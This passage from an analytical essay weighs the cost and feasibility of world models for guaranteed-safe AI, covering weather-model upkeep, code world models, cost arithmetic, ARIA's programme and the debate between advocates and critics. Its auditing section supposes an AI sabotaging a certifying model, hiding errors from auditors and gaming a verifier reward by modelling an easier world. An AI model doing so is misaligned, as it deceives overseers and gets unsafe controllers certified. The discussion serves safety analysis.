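where the layer forces *c* to lie between 0 and 1. This guarantees that the part never exceeds the whole, whatever the network has learned, and a verifier could rely on it. It doesn't guarantee that either amount is right, and the new layer doesn't enforce conservation of mass or energy.

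Learned models need upkeep too. In May 2026, ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system, including its treatment of snow on sea ice. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, report that this made ECMWF's existing learned model, the AIFS, perform worse because the upgrade changed the data it starts from. Retraining the AIFS with five months of data from prototypes of the upgrade helped, but errors in Arctic surface temperature, measured against ECMWF's own analysis, were still up to 30% larger than before the upgrade. According to an ECMWF (2026) presentation, future upgrades of the physics system will very probably require an AIFS upgrade as well.

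The upkeep improved AIFS as well as repairing it. The new version adds forecasts of waves and snow cover, and ECMWF (2026) reports better results for both than from the physics model.

### World models written as code

A language model can also write a simulator as an ordinary program, which people can read and a verifier can analyse. In *WorldCoder* (2024), Tang, Key and Ellis had a language model write Python code that predicted the result of each action in simple environments, such as a box-pushing puzzle. When a prediction was wrong, the language model revised the code. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach and colleagues applied a similar idea to ten games. In nine of them, a planner that used the generated code to search for moves matched or beat a language model that chose moves directly.

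This method suits games because they are defined by exact rules, so a perfect program exists, whereas a car brake has no such rules. An AI agent could fit the heated tank's cooling rate to old records in seconds, but if those records don't include a day when the ventilation failed, the agent has no data to learn what happens when it does.

Agents can also set up existing engineering simulators. *Foam-Agent* (Yue et al., 2025) reported that its system succeeded on 83.6% of 110 fluid-flow tasks in OpenFOAM, a widely used open-source program. The system used a language model from 2024, so current systems may do considerably better. Automating the setup saves an engineer time, but it doesn't show whether a correctly configured simulation matches an experiment on the equipment someone wants to build.

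In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes combining code-writing with formal verification. A language model would write a program in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models, and an automatic checker would test it against a specification. If the checker found a counterexample, the language model would revise the program or break the task into smaller ones. A robot would then act, collect new observations and repeat the process. This is a research agenda, and Delgrange doesn't report results for the complete loop.

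His example is a warehouse robot that must deliver packages without hitting anyone. The checker can prove that the robot avoids collisions in the program's version of the warehouse. If the program leaves out forklifts, the robot can still hit one even if the proof succeeds.

### Measuring how wrong the abstraction is

Researchers try to deal with this by estimating abstraction error, the difference between the simplified model's predictions and what really happens. Suppose the warehouse model gets at most one step in 1,000 wrong, on average over the robot's journeys. A 100-step delivery then has at most a 10% chance of containing a wrong step. If the verifier proves that the collision risk in the model is below 1%, the real risk is below 11%. The bound is valid but not very useful, and Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative.

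They also tend to assume that the robot will keep going to the same places. Suppose it took a shortcut on one step in 10,000 during training, and the model is wrong about the shortcut every time. This adds only 0.0001 to the average error. If a planner then finds that the shortcut is faster and uses it for every delivery, the model is wrong on every trip. Delgrange wants to update the estimates during use and have the verifier mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has enough data. That seems sensible, but someone then has to collect the data around real forklifts.

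### If coding and calibration were 40% of the cost

AI can help with all six steps of building and maintaining a model, but each includes some work that a computer can't do alone.

| Step | Where AI could cut the cost | What would still cost money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the equations | Suggesting effects from the literature | Discovering effects that nobody has described |
| Obtaining parameters | Extracting published values and fitting existing data | Measuring the particular system |
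| Writing and verifying code | Most programming and many checks | Independent review |
| Running validation experiments | Choosing informative tests | Carrying them out |
| Quantifying uncertainty | Faster surrogates | Measuring how much real parts vary |
| Keeping the model current | Refitting and rewriting | Noticing changes and measuring again |

Suppose that coding and calibration, meaning the fitting of parameters to data somebody already has, make up a share *s* of the total cost, and that AI makes this share *r* times cheaper. The new total, as a fraction of the old one, is

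1 − *s* + *s*/*r*.

With *s* at 40% and *r* at 10, the total falls to 64% of the original. Measurement, validation and everything else then make up about 94% of what remains (60/64). Making AI even better at coding would hardly help after that, since even free code would only bring the total down to 60%.

| Share of cost in coding and calibration | Total if that share halves | Total if it falls tenfold | Total if it becomes free |
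| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 90% | 82% | 80% |
| 40% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| 60% | 70% | 46% | 40% |
| 80% | 60% | 28% | 20% |

A stronger guarantee reduces the share of the total cost that AI saves. If ruling out rarer failures makes the other 60 units ten times as expensive, the model costs 640 units instead of 100. AI still saves 36 units, but that is less than 6% of the total.

The 40% is an assumption. It is probably too low for many factory models, where the geometry is easy to scan and building the model is most of the work. It may be too high for nuclear weapons, where simulation gets about a third of the combined funding for simulation, experiments and fusion in the 2026 US budget, and only part of that third pays for coding.

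Project accounts that recorded staff hours and money for each step would give a better figure, as long as they included failed tests and facilities that somebody else paid for. If those facilities were left out, an AI weather model would appear to need almost no measurement. A controlled experiment like the one with the can press would be better still. Two groups of engineers could model the same machine, one with AI and one without, until their models passed the same validation tests. The researchers could then compare what each group spent on each step.

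### Could AI make the measurements cheaper too?

Optimists can reply that the other 60% isn't fixed. AI can choose better experiments, read the literature and look for conditions in which a model fails.

A well-chosen experiment can save a lot of work. Suppose a thermometer error of 0.1 degrees is the main obstacle to measuring the tank's cooling rate. With the tank 10 degrees above room temperature, one reading gives the rate to within about 0.01 per step. At 40 degrees above, the same thermometer error causes only a quarter as much error in the rate. Averaging *n* independent readings divides random error by √*n*, so one reading at 40 degrees above room temperature is as precise as the average of 16 readings at 10 degrees above.

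A language model could also quickly do much of the reading needed to build a model. The builders of the *E. coli* model reviewed 12,000 papers. The literature would still have gaps, contradictions and values from the wrong species, and only new experiments can resolve some of these.

AI could save the most by searching for counterexamples. If a model fails in one in a million ordinary situations, random testing needs about a million tests to find a failure. Finding one takes only about 100 tests if an AI system can identify a group of situations in which the model fails one time in 100. Engineers can then correct the model. But if the search finds nothing, they can't claim that failures are rarer than one in a million unless they know how likely the search was to find a failure if there were any. Statisticians can correct for deliberately chosen tests when they know how often each situation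 occurs in real use, but they are least likely to know this for unprecedented situations.

ECMWF has also tried to build a weather archive without most of the physics. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* describes a version of AIFS trained directly on observations. This version reconstructed 42 years of weather in one working day, whereas each ten-year block of ERA6 takes over a year. Its grid is much coarser, at about 112 kilometres, and it underestimates the strength of hurricanes. ECMWF says ERA5 and ERA6 will remain the trusted basis for training data. Even so, the result is strong evidence that AI can reduce the cost of turning measurements into an archive, although the satellites and weather stations cost as much as before.

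### Auditing a model that an AI wrote

If people don't trust an AI system to control a power grid, they have little reason to trust another one to write the model used to certify the first. An AI system could deliberately get a dangerous controller approved by leaving one effect out of the model or changing one coefficient. An accidental error could have the same result. For the heated tank, an error of two percentage points in the cooling rate made the guarantee false.

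Some proposed training methods could make this worse. Delgrange suggests using the verifier's results as a reward for the language model that writes the world model. The language model could earn that reward by describing a warehouse in which the specification is easy to satisfy, such as one without forklifts. He also lets the language model revise the specification when circumstances change, so the people responsible would need to approve both the world model and the specification.

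A second AI system could check the first, but it may have the same weaknesses. Wang and colleagues point out that when a model evaluates an AI system, the value of the evidence depends on how independent the two are. Zhang and colleagues found that their AI weather models tended to make errors on the same events, perhaps because they had learned from the same data.

Human review is slow. The program for the first whole-cell model runs to nearly 3,000 pages. At 50 lines per page and an assumed 150 lines per hour, one careful reading takes about 1,000 hours, or half a working year. Reviewers would also have to check where the parameters came from. If an audit costs a quarter as much as coding and calibration did before AI, the total in the earlier example rises from 64 units to 74. If it costs half as much, the total rises to 84, and more than half of the saving is gone.

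Training AIFS takes about three days, but ECMWF tested pre-operational versions for 16 months, from October 2023 until February 2025, running them four times a day for a total of roughly 2,000 forecasts. Six months after the launch, ECMWF still had to release a new version to correct a problem with rainfall. ECMWF's staff weren't looking for sabotage, and they could compare every forecast with real weather.

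Developers can make audits easier by requiring short programs, a source for every parameter, and proofs that a small, trusted program can check. They can also withhold some measurements from the AI system and test its model on them. This test catches a model that fits only the data the system was given, but not errors about conditions nobody has measured.

Auditors can also estimate what share of errors they find. Suppose a colleague secretly adds 20 errors to the model, and the auditors find 16 of them along with 8 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the auditors catch about 80%, so the model had about 10 real errors and about 2 remain. An AI system that deliberately hid errors would choose ones that are harder to find, so the number remaining could be much higher.

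## What do advocates and critics of guaranteed-safe AI conclude from the engineering record?

Advocates and critics agree that a proof about an AI system is only as good as the world model it relies on. Critics point out that engineers work with estimates, tests and safety margins. They doubt that anyone will build good enough models in time for the most dangerous AI systems. Advocates reply that a crude model can still support a proof, and that engineers already understand enough valuable systems to start. Andrew Dickson and Nora Ammann have argued the two sides at length, but neither estimates what a world model would cost.

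### The critics' case

Dickson's main objection is that proofs cover symbols and rules, and nobody has a complete set of rules for the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that software bugs wouldn't make the lander fail. The proofs didn't cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the lander's computer. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would only cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

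Dickson makes a similar point about self-driving cars. Their developers use formal verification for parts of the software, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Such a proof would be worth a lot of money, so Dickson takes its absence as evidence that it isn't practical. There are small exceptions, such as the factory light curtain, but he is right that nothing comparable exists for a car in traffic.

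Engineers usually work with estimates. They can model the forces on a bridge and say roughly how likely it is to fail, but Dickson thinks such figures come more often from past results than from models. He would find guaranteed-safe AI much more reasonable if its advocates promised only rough failure rates.

He also argues that measuring a system's starting state is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling it. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain. The map takes up 1.4 petabytes, and people still had to correct it by hand. At that rate, a whole brain would fill 1.4 billion one-terabyte drives.

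Even a valid proof might describe a different machine from the one a customer receives. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie each certificate to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. These measures would stop someone from swapping the certificate, but they wouldn't have revealed the contaminated metal in Pratt & Whitney's engine discs.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants safety research to include it, but he argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only shifts the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers used that time to ask directly what could go wrong and why. He also objects that nobody can prove DNA safe for humans. Steve Omohundro answers that he and Max Tegmark had in mind a machine that makes only sequences on an approved list. Whoever approves the list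 would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that replacing general AI with verified software would be uncompetitive. Machine learning will keep outperforming explicit software at some tasks, so people will use it for those and still have to deal with the risks. He doesn't expect AI systems that only answer questions to stay limited to that. A user can ask such a system for the best next action, carry it out automatically and repeat, which turns the tool into an agent.

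Omohundro's design avoids part of this objection because it keeps the machine-learned system. The system can compute in any way, but a gatekeeper allows an action only with a valid proof that the action meets the specification. Checking a proof takes little computation. If the world model is too coarse, though, the system won't be able to prove the safety of many good actions, and a competitor without a gatekeeper will take them.

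### What the advocates concede and dispute

Ammann accepts in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the guarantees apply to a model and that no model is perfect. She also accepts that today's formally verified systems take a lot of labour to build and are simpler than the ones she is aiming for. She argues in defence that a model must be sound but need not be detailed.

She applies the same reasoning to Dickson's point about starting conditions. Suppose the engineers know the heated tank's starting temperature only to within 3 degrees. Any difference in temperature shrinks to nine tenths of its size at each step, so the uncertainty falls to about 1 degree after 10 steps and to less than 0.4 after 20. The engineers can add 3 degrees to their safety margin instead of using a more accurate thermometer.

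In a chaotic system, errors grow instead. If they double at each step, an initial error of a thousandth of a degree becomes about 1 degree after 10 steps and about 1,000 degrees after 20. A real system would reach its physical limits before then, but the forecast would already be useless. Extending a useful forecast by 10 steps would require a starting measurement about a thousand times more precise. Ammann therefore restricts her claim to domains that chaos doesn't dominate.

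This answers Dickson's point about starting conditions but doesn't resolve the broader problem of measurement. A wider margin for the starting state wouldn't have accounted for the tank's ventilation failure or supplied the control settings missing from the 1996 grid model.

Ammann also argues that there are options between certainty and mere estimates. A proof can establish that two subsystems never run at the same time, or that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding its limit. A weaker kind of proof shows only that a calculation will approach a correct bound if it runs long enough, so nobody can fully trust its current figure. All of these guarantees are relative to the model. If engineers have only estimated how often the model is wrong, a proven 1% is still an estimate about the real world. The two sides disagree less on this point than they appear to.

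She claims that an explicit model has the advantage of written assumptions. Any approach to AI safety has to assume something about the world, and outsiders can see and dispute assumptions that are written down. That is a real benefit, especially over a safety case that rests on the undocumented judgment of the company selling the system, but it doesn't make the assumptions any easier to test.

One of her examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, and a simplified version with three extra springs was good enough. She acknowledges that this model has no certified error bound, so it is evidence only that crude models can produce good performance, which critics don't deny. Omohundro's example of computer chips is closer to what she needs. Chip designers follow conservative design rules that give strong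 assurance that the chip will work, without modelling everything that happens inside it. Chip makers can establish such rules because they control the factory and make the same parts in huge numbers.

In the comments on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound models can be tight enough to be useful. He likes her plan to monitor the system while it runs, but says monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. That objection seems mistaken, because a monitor checks whether the world still behaves as the model permits. It is harder to know whether a backup can act in time, particularly on a grid, where a generator can fall out of step within seconds.

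### Which domains matter?

Ammann considers power grids, supply chains, and research and development processes suitable for guaranteed-safe AI. She excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She also excludes chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally.

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of near-future AI to argue that it is important. He adds that the two arguments often come from different advocates. Another commenter asks what fraction of economically valuable work the approach could cover, but Ammann's post gives no figure.

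She answers the general complaint by arguing that narrow applications can still reduce large risks. Verified software and better-protected power and water systems would make it harder for a criminal or a rogue AI system to cause a disaster. Someone could accept this and still think it leaves the main problem, the behaviour of general AI systems, to other methods. Better evidence about the cost of grid models wouldn't settle that disagreement.

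The engineering record could help clarify what "well understood" means. Physicists understand electricity well, yet US regulators found that many models of solar and wind plants didn't match the equipment. In 2024, Ammann's programme at ARIA, then led by Dalrymple, invited applications in domains without unsolved scientific problems, where the difficulty was that "there's just a lot of moving parts". The grid fits that description, but modelling it requires finding out what all the parts are doing, and many of them belong to companies with little reason to help.

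### ARIA's trial in physical domains

That 2024 call began the most direct trial so far. Its stated aim was to challenge the claim that guaranteed-safe AI adds no economic value beyond mainstream AI. About ten teams would share £5.4 million, or roughly £540,000 each, for pilots lasting 12 to 15 months. They would draft models by hand or find existing ones, collect data and work out what users needed. Two to four teams would then share a little over £8 million to build a proof of concept and then a product. The most ambitious goal was for an operator to be using such a product by 2028.

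The second phase therefore allowed about £2–4 million per application, plus software tools from the rest of the programme. Rolls-Royce and its partners had £14.7 million for ASiMoV and still didn't compare the project's largest published engine simulation with measurements. ARIA's budget might have been enough for a coarse model of a well-chosen problem, particularly if partners supplied the data, but it looks small for a model that engineers would have to validate from scratch.

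Dalrymple mentions pilots with AstraZeneca on simulating the manufacture of biological drugs and with Lindus Health on designing clinical trials. Another pilot, the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, ran from February 2025 to May 2026 and concerned the electric cars, heat pumps and batteries joining Britain's grid. There will be millions of these devices, too many for one central computer to direct. The Oxford team says grid operators have not adopted AI to direct them because it lacks safety guarantees.

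The supply-chain team, led by the start-up HASH, has published the most detailed findings, in ARIA's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*. It interviewed more than 80 people from more than 40 drug companies and related firms. Getting usable data was the most consistent barrier to a pilot. Some factory equipment stores its data only locally, and some applications would need new sensors. Suppliers may be unable or unwilling to share what they know. Many important decisions also depend on experience that staff have never recorded. This is a particular problem for responding to disruptions, because past decisions are few and the reasons for them are often lost.

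HASH generated realistic artificial data to build prototypes without access to company records, but it acknowledges that validation still requires the real data. This supports Dickson's view that measurement is the difficult part, even in a domain that Ammann considers suitable. HASH doesn't report measured errors for its models or what they cost to build, so its report provides good evidence about obstacles but little about price.

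HASH lists several safety rules for a proposed AI system that would monitor shipments of medicines that must stay cold and reroute any that are likely to get too warm. The rules need very different models, which shows how much the choice of safety rule affects the amount of modelling.

| Safety rule | What the world model has to contain |
| --- | --- |
| Never deliver a batch that has failed or still needs an assessment | The status of each batch and the steps between quarantine and delivery |
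| Never take stock from a higher-priority destination for a lower-priority one | Current stock, orders and priorities at every site |
| Never choose an action that makes overheating more likely | Weather, delays, packaging and handling on every available route |

In a post for Ink & Switch, a research lab, HASH's Dei Vilkinsons describes modelling such processes with Petri nets. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens, such as batches of vaccine, move between places, such as a lorry, a warehouse and quarantine. A token can move only when the conditions for that step are met. To check the first rule in the table, a verifier could search the diagram for any route from quarantine to a patient that skips the quality check. If no such route exists, the rule holds as long as staff follow the diagram.

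The third rule is much harder because it compares the risks of actions whose outcomes depend on weather and customs queues. HASH's team uses an extended Petri net in which a batch's temperature can change continuously and randomly as it travels. The team can write the model this way, but someone still has to find the information it needs, such as how long customs will hold a shipment in August.

On its longest-range forecasts, HASH also comes close to Dickson's position. It says that for decisions about factory capacity 5 to 10 years ahead, the system could offer only probability estimates under different assumptions. HASH thinks these would still be more robust than planners' current methods, which is plausible, but few people would call them guarantees.

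### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA stopped this plan partway through. It cancelled an £18 million award for machine-learning research and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. In a November 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said that each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many abilities the programme needed would soon exist anyway. He had also thought it more likely than not that he would turn down every applicant.

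The programme then dropped the second phase for physical applications. First-phase projects could run to their planned end, and the programme considered extensions for a few teams. It again gave the pace of AI progress as the reason. The original plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong. Ammann, who had taken over from Dalrymple as director, adds in the May 2026 thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple had also pointed out that researchers get feedback much faster in information technology.

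None of these reasons is about the cost of physical models, so the change isn't evidence that such models cost too much. But because of the change, nobody found out whether £2–4 million was enough to build one.

The new focus won't answer that question soon. In 2024 the programme had left verified software out of its main scope because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable. According to the call, such software also needs hardly any separate world model, since the specification contains most of what the proof requires. DARPA, a US defence research agency, had shown in its HACMS programme that verified software could resist sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The proofs took the most work in that programme, and they became much harder as the software grew. AI may greatly reduce that work without making a power grid any easier to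 measure.

Some physical work continues. HASH planned pilots with multinational companies for 2026, and Vilkinsons says HASH is applying the programme's technology in production. HASH has favoured pilots that need little new hardware and involve people who can already explain how they make decisions, so even good results may understate the cost of harder cases. Ammann's programme ends in late 2027 and hasn't decided whether to invite another round of applications before then.

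### How much could a guarantee be worth?

ARIA chose domains where it expected large benefits. In an April 2025 call, it put the value of full deployment in a suitable domain at billions of pounds. Ammann's 2026 thesis gives a figure of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The two may be consistent, since £300 million a year comes to £3 billion over ten years. Both figures describe what ARIA was looking for, not measured savings.

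The electricity grid is one place such a sum could come from. According to Dalrymple, Britain's grid operator spends over £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand, so an AI system that saved a tenth of that would be worth about £300 million a year. The potential savings in drug supply are also large. HASH cites an estimate that Europe loses €4 billion a year to waste in the vaccine cold chain, though a controller could prevent only part of it.

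A model that lasts ten years and needs yearly upkeep of 15% of its build price costs a quarter of that price each year. A benefit of £300 million a year could therefore justify spending up to £1.2 billion on building the model, if the controller cost nothing. But the operator should count only the benefit that depends on the guarantee, so the model is worth much less if most of the savings are possible without one. The shares of the £300 million in the table are invented.

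| Situation | Yearly benefit that depends on the guarantee | Highest build cost worth paying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator won't use AI without a guarantee, and the model is tight enough to allow the full saving | £300 million | £1.2 billion |
| The operator won't use AI without a guarantee, but a coarse model forces it to keep large reserves | £60 million | £240 million |
| Unguaranteed AI with human approval already provides 95% of the saving | £15 million | £60 million |

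The first two rows would allow for a project the size of CASL, the US reactor simulation programme, which received $122 million for its first five years. No row would allow for anything like the US nuclear weapons simulation programme, which costs more each year than the whole benefit. CASL's software doesn't provide the error bounds that a proof needs, so matching its budget wouldn't ensure a usable world model.

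The difference between the first two rows is the value of a tighter model. Hatfield-Dodds in effect expects sound models to be so loose that almost no benefit remains, while Ammann expects a useful amount to remain. Ammann's expectation clearly holds for a light curtain. For a grid, whether it holds depends on how many simultaneous failures the model has to allow.

Delay could matter more than the build cost. If a guaranteed system takes five years longer to arrive than an unguaranteed one, its owner gives up £1.5 billion of savings, which is more than the highest build cost in the table. Few companies would wait that long if the unguaranteed system seemed to work, and the Pentagon kept buying F-35s while it waited for its simulator.

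How long adopters will wait for a world model depends on what they can do in the meantime. Many of the people HASH interviewed wanted to review, change and approve an AI system's recommendations in the near term, rather than automate fully. Staff who can't follow the system's reasoning often redo the analysis by hand, so a safety guarantee could save them some work, but a drug company can get much of the benefit of AI without one. A grid operator can't have a person approve every charging decision for millions of cars. If the Oxford team is right that grid operators won't adopt AI for this task without safety guarantees, those operators have much more reason than drug companies to pay for a world model and wait for it.
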